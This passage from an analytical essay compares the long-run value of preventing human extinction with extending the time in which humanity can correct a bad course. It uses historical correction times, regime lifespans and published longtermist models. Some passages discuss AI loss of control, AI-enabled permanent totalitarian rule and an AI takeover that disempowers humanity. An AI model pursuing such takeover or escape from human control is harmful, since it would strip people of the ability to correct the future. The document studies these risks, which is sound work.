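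Gan's figures of 75 per cent and 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan did not estimate them from data. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, also gives both figures, but warns that they describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk. It also reports a case with a total risk of 25 per cent and a version with a takeoff of 36 months.

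Suppose, for illustration, that the window closes only through such a loss of control, and that it never closes if humans are still in control after the 18 months. At a correction rate of 2 per cent a year, people would correct only about 3 per cent of bad trajectories in that time even without a loss of control, so q is close to the chance that humans keep control. If the total risk is 75 per cent, q is 0.26 and survival is worth between 5 and 6. If the total risk is 25 per cent, q is 0.75 and survival is worth 35. Over so short a period, the value of survival depends almost entirely on the total risk and hardly at all on the shape of the curve.

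The total depends on what developers do. In Gan's scenario, a lab can put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow its original development schedule, starting later. Computing power quadruples every year, so a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its capacity for development that would have taken half. If safety research is productive enough to meet the regulator's limits, one version of this policy leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, but Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive it is. Rivals also limit how long a lab can delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

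*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) concerns a different failure, in which people keep the power to change course but stop learning that they need to. It contains a model of people and AI systems that update their beliefs partly by trusting one another. If N is the number of agents and λ₁ and λ₂ are the degrees of trust between humans and AI, the outcome depends on whether

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

is more than 1. In simulations with a value of 0.9, the group's beliefs converged on the truth. With a value of 1.1, they converged on something false in all 15 runs. The model has no dates, so it gives neither a correction rate nor a closing rate. It does suggest that the ability to notice mistakes might not fade gradually. If λ₁ × λ₂ is 0.01, the group is just below the threshold with 100 agents and just above it with 102, although nobody has come to trust the AI any more than before.

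## Historical records and forecasts of AI arrival

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can measure how fast people would correct a bad trajectory afterward, or how soon they would lose the chance to do so. But historians know how long people took to correct some large mistakes, and political scientists have measured how long constitutions and dictatorships last. These records give a rough starting point for the models, although each measures something slightly different from the quantities the models use.

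### How long three corrections took

In 1783 Quakers sent the British Parliament its first petition against the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, although the people it freed had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use in refrigerators around 1930 and later in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and nearly all legal production had ended by 2010.

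Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Two years later, at a conference called by the Surgeon General, several scientists warned that the exhaust would slowly poison people in cities. The US government ordered the first cuts to the lead in petrol in 1973, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

| Correction | Warning | Decision | Completion | Years to decision | Years to completion |
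|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery in the British Empire | 1783 | 1833 | 1838 | 50 | 55 |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1987 | 2010 | 13 | 36 |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | 1973 | 2021 | 48 | 96 |

If corrections arrive at a constant rate, the usual estimate of that rate, c, is the number of corrections divided by the total years of waiting. If waiting ends at the decision, there were 3 corrections in 111 years, so c is 2.7 per cent a year. If it ends at completion, there were 3 in 187 years, so c is 1.6 per cent. The earlier worked example used 2 per cent, which is between the two. With that example's other values, the break-even window is about 7 years at the higher rate and 12 at the lower one.

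With only three events, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 2.7 per cent would run from about 0.6 to 6.5 per cent, even if they were a random sample. The dates also involve judgement. Counting from 1688, when a group in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery, lowers the figure from 2.7 to 1.5 per cent.

The larger problem is that these cases are on the list because people corrected them. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences warned that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by about 3°C, and global emissions have risen a great deal since. If, for illustration, seven other mistakes of similar size had each gone uncorrected for a century after the first warning, the estimate would be 3 corrections in 811 years, or 0.37 per cent a year, and the break-even window would rise to 54 years. Statisticians can make this adjustment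 properly when they know how many mistakes remain uncorrected, but nobody has a full list of them, and some have not been noticed yet.

Lists of famous corrections also leave out quick corrections, which biases the estimate the other way. For example, thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, came off the West German market in 1961, four years after its launch.

All three corrections were also smaller than redirecting a civilisation. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. Lead in petrol damaged the catalytic converters that American carmakers were about to fit, which gave regulators a second reason to act. Ending slavery was harder, and Parliament paid the slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending.

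AI might speed up corrections like these, but by very different amounts. The harm from CFCs took about 44 years to discover, and ending their production took another 36. If AI had made the discovery ten times faster, the whole process would have taken about 40 years instead of 80. The same speedup would have saved less than two of the 98 years it took to phase out leaded petrol, because the warning came almost at once and the delay came afterwards. Ending slavery did not depend on a discovery. Enslaved people had resisted it from the start, and the delay was in getting people with power to act. AI could help with that too, by finding cheaper substitutes or better bargains, but it could equally help people who profit from a mistake to defend it.

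### How long constitutions last

People who write a constitution are trying to settle how their country will be governed after them. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) measures how often such attempts last. It identifies 792 constitutions adopted by independent states since 1789, of which 192 were still in force in 2006. Unlike the list of corrections, this dataset includes cases that have not ended yet, and the paper's method accounts for them.

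Constitutions last an estimated 17 years on average. Half have ended by age 18, and 19 per cent survive to age 50. A constant yearly risk of 3.9 per cent would produce the first proportion, and one of 3.3 per cent the second, so a constant rate describes the first fifty years tolerably well. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe and about 10 in Africa.

The same researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, estimates that half of constitutions have ended by age 19. In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009), Elkins quoted a curve from the book in which the yearly risk peaks at about 2.7 per cent at age 15 and falls to 2 per cent by age 50. The curve is hard to reconcile with the 19-year figure, because if the risk never rose above 2.7 per cent, about 60 per cent of constitutions would still be in force after 19 years. The 19-year figure fits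 the 2007 estimates much better.

None of these rates can serve directly as the closing rate, k. When a country discards its constitution, an attempt to fix the future has failed, which is more like a closed window reopening. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the people in charge may not change. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, and Elkins and colleagues describe its government as consistently authoritarian. Chile, by contrast, returned to democracy but kept the constitution that Pinochet commissioned, with substantial amendments.

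Constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer. Elkins and colleagues argue that the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows, and that such a leader has less reason to discard a constitution that can be amended. This is encouraging for anyone who wants institutions that are both durable and open to correction. But easy amendment also helped presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia lift their own term limits.

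### How long autocracies last

Autocratic regimes are a closer match for a future in which mistakes can no longer be corrected. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz catalogued 280 of them that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules about which group supplies the leaders and shapes policy, so a regime can outlast its leader. Leaders lost power after about seven years on average, half the average life of a regime. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median for military regimes and for those built around one man was only 8. About 2 per cent of monarchies failed each year, compared with about 13 per cent of military regimes.

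When a dictatorship falls, people often do not regain their choices, because more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. The median regime lasted 14 years, which implies that about 5 per cent fall each year. If slightly fewer than half of those falls lead to democracy, a little under 2.5 per cent of autocracies become democracies each year. On the Polity scale, which political scientists use to score how democratic a country is, the median unbroken period of autocracy is 28 years, which also implies about 2.5 per cent a year.

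How a regime falls also seems to affect whether democracy follows. Fewer than one in five regimes brought down by force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or changes made by insiders. Geddes and colleagues warn that this comparison does not control for other differences between the countries.

If closed windows reopened at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year, they would stay closed for 40 years on average and do almost no harm over the long run. In the worked example with a ten-year window and a future of a million years, survival would be worth almost exactly 50, the most it can be worth when people can only stop a bad trajectory. Anyone who thinks lock-in greatly reduces the value of survival must therefore expect windows to reopen much less often after transformative AI than they have in the past.

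Regimes also break down less regularly than an average suggests. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1 to 5 per cent of regimes broke down in a typical year, compared with about 20 per cent in 1848. The count of regimes depends on a low threshold for what ends one. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy. For example, Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, whereas Djuve and colleagues split it at the invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953.

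Regime lifetimes also vary widely. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?* contrasts the Sultanate of Oman, which has survived for centuries, with Bolivia, where regimes have lasted four and a half years on average since 1825. *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (2026) finds that the time countries spend in one kind of regime has a heavy tail, so very long stays are much more common than they would be if countries left at a constant rate. If so, a regime that has already lasted a long time is more likely to continue than a new one. The median lifetime is a poor guide to the regimes that matter most for lock-in, since a single long-lived regime would be enough to cause it if that regime governed the whole world.

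### Estimates of permanent totalitarian rule

*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008) directly estimates the chance of such a regime at 5 per cent, the figure mentioned earlier. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare 2024), written for 80,000 Hours, estimates it by multiplying three probabilities.

| Estimate | What would happen | Period | Chance | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
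| Caplan | A world totalitarian government emerges and lasts at least 1,000 years | Next 1,000 years | 5 per cent | 0.005 per cent |
| Clare | A totalitarian regime entrenches itself for many millennia or for ever | Roughly the next century | 0.3 per cent | 0.003 per cent |

These figures are better treated as a minimum for the closing rate k, because they cover only totalitarianism and spread the risk evenly over time. If k equalled these figures, the window would last roughly 20,000 or 30,000 years on average, and people would correct nearly every bad trajectory in time.

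Caplan admits that his estimate involves guesswork, but he also says how it would change with circumstances. His probability is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He must therefore give a single world state at most a 20 per cent chance, because a higher chance would raise his overall estimate above 5 per cent. Technology changes his estimate much less. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would raise it to 10 per cent if governments heavily regulated the screening, and lower it to 3 per cent if parents were free to choose.

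Clare expects other countries to resist any attempt at permanent rule, because a lasting totalitarian superpower would be bad for all of them. Althaus singles out this argument as a likely point of disagreement.

### Whether the past is a guide

In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived and asks whether this was inherent in such regimes or accidental. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. 80,000 Hours attributes the regimes' endings to war, internal resistance and failed successions. Past rulers died, had rivals and depended on people who might turn against them. AI might remove each of these weaknesses, as the last section described.

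The historical data suggest that the three weaknesses were not equally important. In the list of regime endings compiled by Djuve and colleagues, the natural death of the leader is the least common. Coups of all kinds are the most common, followed by changes guided by the people in power. So a ruler who never aged would remove only a small part of the historical risk, while one who could copy loyal staff would remove much more. The data may understate the risk from aging, though, because a leader's death can also set off a coup or reform that is recorded under another heading.

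How much AI reduces the risk of collapse also matters. Suppose a regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, made up of 3 points from insiders, 1 from popular uprisings and 1 from foreign powers, so that it lasts 20 years on average. If AI removed the danger from insiders and uprisings, the regime would last 100 years on average. It would become permanent only if the foreign threat disappeared too, which may be why Caplan's estimate depends so heavily on the number of countries. To cut the total risk to 1 in a million a year, AI would have to make the regime 50,000 times less likely to fall each year than the dictatorships of the last century.

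That is a demanding standard, but the data can't show that it can't be met, since no ruler has yet had the tools in question. The absence of a permanent world regime in 5,000 years of recorded history is also weak evidence, because until recently nobody could have governed the whole world even briefly. 80,000 Hours points out that new technology could also help resistance movements, for example by making it easier for people to share information.

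### When the clock starts

There are far more forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive than estimates of either rate, but they cover only the start of the window. They also use different definitions of arrival. On Metaculus in July 2026, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI was August 2028. That question requires one system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on language puzzles and school mathematics, and learn an old video game. The median for a stricter question, which also requires a longer Turing test and the ability to assemble a model car, was October 2032.

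*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a much harder definition, which requires AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree this has happened before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The AI Futures Project separates several milestones, and 18 months pass between the first and the last in the takeoff scenario that Gan used. If the window for correcting mistakes lasts only a few years, it matters which milestone marks its start.

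None of these thresholds is the same as transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the world. If the correction and closing rates after arrival stay the same, the arrival date does not change q, the chance of timely correction, but an earlier date leaves less time to correct existing mistakes under present conditions. At a correction rate of 2 per cent a year, people would correct about 4 per cent of these mistakes by August 2028, 11 per cent by October 2032 and 38 per cent by 2050.

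Expert surveys rarely cover irreversible outcomes other than extinction. A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), comes closest. For one question, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. When organisers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event, the mean was 50.5 per cent, but the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject.

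The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which the argument for survival has to treat separately. Extinction is the alternative to survival, while permanent disempowerment is one way survival could go wrong, leaving people alive but unable to correct anything. A respondent who answered 5 per cent might have been thinking almost entirely of one or the other.

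## Preventing extinction compared with keeping correction possible

Someone who wants the long-run future to go well can try to make human extinction less likely or to give survivors more time to correct a bad course. Which does more good depends largely on how long the window for correction would last without intervention. The earlier worked example, in which a good trajectory is worth 100, a bad one is worth −120 and the two are equally likely, gives a rough comparison.

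Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding extinction. Since extinction is worth zero, the expected value of the future is

0.9 × (−10 + 60q)

where q is the chance of timely correction. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point changes 0.9 to 0.91. Adding ten years to the mean window raises q instead. The correction rate is still 1 in 50 a year.

| Mean window now (years) | Gain from one point less extinction risk | Gain from ten more years of mean window |
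|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.05 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

With a ten-year window, survival is worth nothing in this example, so making it more likely is worth nothing. With a 50-year window, adding ten years is worth as much as cutting extinction risk by 12 percentage points, which is more than the total risk of 10%. Preventing extinction becomes as valuable as adding time when the mean window reaches 210 years. With a window that long, people would correct most bad trajectories anyway, so survival is worth a lot and extra time adds little.

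An optimist gets a different answer. If nine in ten trajectories start out good, cutting extinction risk by one point gains 0.84 with a 50-year window, while extending the window by ten years gains only 0.49. If good trajectories can also go bad at the rate used earlier, the extension would lose about 0.9.

These figures don't account for how much effort either change would take or whether anyone could bring it about. A percentage point and a decade are arbitrary units, and there seems to be no published estimate of the effort needed to lengthen the window by a decade. The table does show how much harder one change could be than the other and still be the better choice. With a 50-year window, adding ten years is better if it takes less than about 12 times the effort of cutting extinction risk by one percentage point.

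*Beyond Existential Risk* lists ways to allow more time for correction. Governments could agree to slow the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), write treaties that lapse unless states renew them, or temporarily ban claims to resources in space. In the simple model, these measures would lower the closing rate. The paper also suggests encouraging widespread moral reflection before any lock-in, which would raise the correction rate or the chance that the trajectory starts out good.

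### The case for working on quality

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) treats the value of the future as the product of two numbers, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that destroys nearly all value, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is how good the future will be if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best future it could feasibly reach.

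In his main illustration, the chance of surviving is 80 per cent, and flourishing, the expected value of the future if we survive, is 10 per cent of the best feasible value. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making every surviving future the best one would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of the missing 90 per cent), which is 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing the risk altogether. If surviving were 99 per cent and flourishing 1 per cent, the ratio would be 9,801 instead of 36.

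The worked example happens to give the same ratio. With a 50-year window and a 90 per cent chance of survival, ending all extinction risk adds 2, and making every trajectory a good one adds 72. If later people can only stop bad trajectories, even a window that never closed would add only 27 of the 72. The rest would have to come from better odds of starting on a good trajectory, or from later people being able to redirect bad ones.

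The ratio compares the sizes of two problems, but the larger may be much harder to solve. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view. He thinks work on flourishing is roughly as high a priority as work on survival, and is not confident that it ranks higher. He argues that flourishing gets less attention than it should, because most people already care a great deal about avoiding near-term catastrophe and much less about how good the far future will be.

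He also credits the economist Philip Trammell with the point that preventing extinction saves worlds that came close to it. Such worlds are probably badly coordinated or badly led, so their futures are likely to be worse than average. If their chance of a good trajectory is 40 per cent instead of 50, then with a 50-year window survival is worth 4 instead of 20, and cutting extinction risk by one percentage point gains only 0.04.

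*Beyond Existential Risk* divides the gain from any action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid one. The subscript b stands for doing nothing and x for taking the action. The gain is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The paper calls the term before the plus sign existential impact and the term after it trajectory impact. If the only catastrophe is extinction, the two columns of gains in the table above show these two terms.

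Bostrom's maxipok rule considers only existential impact. The paper gives an example in which the rule recommends the worse option. In it, bioweapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century, and a strong world government would remove that risk. But the government would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent worse at every later time. If a future without either problem is worth 100, forming the government has an expected value of 95 and refusing has an expected value of 99, yet maxipok recommends forming it.

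Some ways of reducing extinction risk could also shorten the window for correcting mistakes. With a 50-year window in the worked example, removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction would not be worthwhile if it shortened the window by about eight months.

Maxipok would still be a good rule if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Moving the world out of the worthless group would then be the only way to do much good. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers three reasons to expect such a split:

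- Any reasonably good society might eventually drift towards the best one. But a dictator could learn what is valuable and not care, or could avoid learning it.
- Value might have a ceiling that many futures would reach. But badness seems to have no matching floor. On such a view, even a minuscule chance of the very worst futures would make humanity's survival bad in expectation.
- The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other likely use. The paper is agnostic about this, but replies that different groups may control different parts of space. If some put their share to the best use and others do not, the total could fall anywhere between the extremes.

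Both sides of the disagreement can favour a longer window, because a permanently bad trajectory is itself an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. If people can turn bad trajectories into good ones, adding ten years to a 50-year window would raise the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points, while cutting extinction risk by one point would raise it by 0.75. Someone who followed maxipok would therefore also choose the extra ten years. The two sides disagree about changes too mild to count as catastrophes, like the 5 per cent loss under the world government.

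### If another civilisation took humanity's place

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that human extinction would probably not leave our part of the universe empty. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle the region at around 50 per cent. If each chance is one half, the chance of a replacement is 75 per cent. If the replacement would be as good as human civilisation in expectation, preventing extinction is worth 75 per cent less than it would be if no replacement were possible.

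Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a similar adjustment, described earlier. In this comparison, it changes only the value of preventing extinction. With a 50-year window, survival is worth 20 and extinction would now be worth 15, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point gains 0.05 instead of 0.20. Extending the window by ten years still gains 2.5, because a longer window helps only if humans survive to use it.

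MacAskill suspects that most readers would expect alien or other non-human civilisations to be worse than ours. That judgement would restore much of the value of preventing extinction, but it would also concede something to him, because it relies on a prediction about the quality of a civilisation over millions of years. The case for preventing AI takeover relies on the same kind of prediction. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so preventing a takeover mainly changes who controls the future rather than whether there is one.

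### Effects that fade

Many people who think the far future is important also think that improvements wear off, while extinction is permanent. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, states this worry precisely and calls it Weak Attractors. Someone might greatly raise the chance that political institutions will be just in 100 years without noticeably changing the chance that they will be just in a million years. Forecasting research does little to ease this worry, because accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens, and Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that extends more than a century ahead.

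His model supposes that events which cancel an action's effect, the nullifying events mentioned earlier, arrive at a constant yearly rate, r. If an action prevents extinction this century, for example, an extinction two centuries later cancels the difference. So would the rise of a new civilisation in the world where humans had died out. The chance that a difference has lasted until time t is exp(−rt), so the expected value of the action is

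p × ∫ v(t) × exp(−rt) dt

where p is the change the action makes in the probability of the better state, and v(t) is the extra value of being in that state for a year. If v is constant, the integral is v/r, and an effect that events cancel ten times less often is worth ten times as much. If humanity spreads through space at a steady speed, v grows roughly with the cube of time. The integral then varies as 1/r⁴, so a tenfold drop in r multiplies the value by about 10,000.

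The model compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative, according to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, is pandemic prevention research aimed at averting an existential catastrophe. The journal version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023), is deliberately conservative about what the research would achieve. The money would pay for about two trillionths of the world's work over the next thousand years, and the paper assumes the reduction in risk is a hundredth of that fraction, or 2 in 100 trillion.

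Even so, in the version where humanity settles space, the research has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.0135 per cent a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Published estimates of near-term existential risk fall both above and below this rate. The highest that Tarsney found, a 50 per cent chance of disaster within a century, implies about 0.7 per cent a year. Most of the others imply at least 0.01 per cent a year.

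Uncertainty about r favours the research, just as uncertainty about a short window favoured survival, because most of the expected value comes from the unlikely cases in which nullifying events almost never happen. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, that case depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and he leaves open whether people should act on those.

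He uses the risk of existential catastrophe as his example because it is easier to quantify, but he intends the model to cover efforts to improve institutions and moral values as well. The value of r is probably much higher for those efforts. Autocracies have historically become democracies at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year, and at that rate an improvement in government would last 40 years on average, far less than 7,400.

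Preventing extinction has a persistence problem of its own, because surviving this century does not guarantee surviving the next. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model due to Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and each brings the same risk of extinction, r. (In this model r is a risk per century.) The expected value of the future is

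v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and do not affect later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Those who survive get this century and all that follows, worth v/r. Multiplying the two cancels r and gives f × v. Halving a 20 per cent risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2 per cent risk. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut saves more of the chance of survival, but the expected future is shorter by the same factor.

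Thorstad finds that if the value of each century grows over time, preventing extinction is worth more, but only modestly so if the risk stays high. With linear growth, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth half a century at 20 per cent risk and 50 centuries at 0.2 per cent. He thinks extinction prevention is most likely to have enormous value under the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. By the same reasoning, if the risk is 20 per cent for this century and the next, then 0.1 per cent from then on, the same cut is worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis is well supported.

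Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the model to single years and varies how long the reduction in risk lasts. One example assumes a time of perils with a 20 per cent risk of extinction over the next century, followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent a year. In that example, halving the risk for five years is worth about as much as 28.6 years of a world like today's.

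Reducing extinction risk is worth more the longer the effect lasts, but with diminishing returns, because little risk is left to reduce once a time of perils has passed. If value stays constant over time, a measure that cuts the risk by 0.01 per cent during a time of perils gains 0.0018 years if its effect lasts one year, 0.088 years if it lasts 50 and 0.31 years if it lasts 2,000. Muñoz Morán suggests that effects are unlikely to last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because somebody else might have taken the same step later. Assumptions about growth matter even more, since the same measure can be worth millions of times more if value grows with the cube of time.

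The report leaves option value and efforts to improve trajectories for later research. It also raises the question of persistence, and here a policy that keeps the window open longer can achieve most of its possible gain without lasting for ever, at least when the window is short. Suppose the closing rate is 10 per cent a year and a policy halves it, which doubles the mean window from 10 years to 20. In the worked example, the gain is 6.4 if the policy lasts for ever, 6.2 if it lasts 50 years and 1.9 if it lasts only five. The 50-year gain is close to the permanent one because by then people have nearly always corrected their course or lost the chance to.

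A constant risk of extinction in later centuries would do little to change how preventing extinction compares with keeping correction possible. It would make the future shorter, which shrinks the value of good and bad trajectories alike, so the gains from both kinds of work would fall in roughly the same proportion.

### How lock-in changes the comparison

Lock-in makes it harder to correct a bad trajectory, but it also stops later events from undoing a good change. So an improvement made today only has to last until lock-in.

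The table uses the same rates as before in the two-way version of the simple model, in which good trajectories can also go bad. The last column adds a third option, raising the chance that the trajectory starts out good from 50 to 51 per cent.

| Mean window now (years) | One point less extinction risk | Ten more years of mean window | One point better odds of a good start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.03 | 9.6 | 1.8 |
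| 10 | 0.03 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The units are arbitrary, but the direction of change down each column is informative. As the time left for correcting mistakes increases, preventing extinction becomes more valuable, and a better start becomes less valuable because later events undo it.

This makes some common combinations of beliefs hard to hold together. A person who dismisses work on values because its effects will fade is assuming that the future will stay changeable for a long time, which makes the argument from option value strong. A person who expects AI to lock in the course of civilisation within a decade cannot rely on option value, but has good reason to think that improvements made before then will last. It is inconsistent to claim both that later generations will be unable to change anything and that everything done now will fade.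 Advocates of improving the quality of the future also cannot claim that their improvements will be permanent while relying on later generations to correct any mistakes in them.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that outcomes other than extinction can also last, and judges lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. It adds that scepticism about persistence supports a narrower rule than maxipok. If only extinction lasts, the aim should be for any civilisation started by humans to survive, even one run by AI systems that have replaced them. A sceptic would then have little long-run reason to put AI alignment first.

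Locked-in values may not be good ones. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that values could become locked in but doubt that a concern for the far future would be among them. They think people will remain partial to themselves and those close to them unless humans undergo moral enhancement. They also argue that harming is easier than benefiting, so the side effects of self-interested action tend to be harmful. If they are right, having little time to correct mistakes makes a good start less likely, although a good start would last longer.

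In Thorstad's models, preventing extinction has enormous value mainly if the risk of extinction falls and then stays low for a very long time. A world government that permanently controlled dangerous technology could keep the risk low, which might raise the value of preventing extinction by making the future longer. But the same government could also make a bad future impossible to correct, which might lower that value.

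### Reasons that do not depend on the far future

These comparisons count only the long run. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that much greater spending on preventing global disasters is justified even without counting the long run. They apply the standard cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety and pollution.

The calculation starts from Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85 per cent chance per decade of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. An average American would then have roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster during the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

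They propose a set of measures including vaccine prototypes, better laboratory safety, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

1. A disaster would kill at least five in nine people, so the cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
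2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
5. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, and their share is about $517 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even without counting foreigners or people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction, which would raise the benefit-cost ratio above 5.

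The 0.1-point reduction is the weakest assumption. It is a judgement that they defend as a low bar, though they acknowledge lacking the space to defend it fully. If the true reduction were below about 0.08 points, and the other inputs kept their conservative values, the measures would cost more than they were worth to Americans now alive.

This argument still holds if the window is short, because people alive today want to avoid dying in a pandemic or a nuclear war whatever happens in the 22nd century. Someone with a strongly downside-focused view might still reject it, thinking that the suffering in a bad long-run future outweighs billions of early deaths. But a government does not need to resolve that dispute before funding vaccines. Shulman and Thornley also argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight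 to future generations. They think voters would accept the cost-benefit policy but reject the other because it would require extreme sacrifices today.

Their figures also give a benchmark for the missing costs. Even if the whole 0.1-point reduction were a reduction in extinction risk, its long-run value in the worked example with a 50-year window would equal that of lengthening the mean window by about 27 days. If governments could lengthen it by more than that for $400 billion, the long-run gain would be larger, though the money would not buy the same protection for people alive now. Some of the same spending might both protect them and lengthen the window, since research on AI alignment makes both mass death and a takeover less likely.

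A short window for correcting mistakes does not justify making extinction more likely. Oswald-Drummond, whose essay argues that option value fails where people most need it, rejects that inference. The worked example also gives it little support. Even with a five-year window, one more point of extinction risk would gain only 0.05, while extending the window by ten years would gain 7.6. Nobody can be sure that the window is as short as five years.
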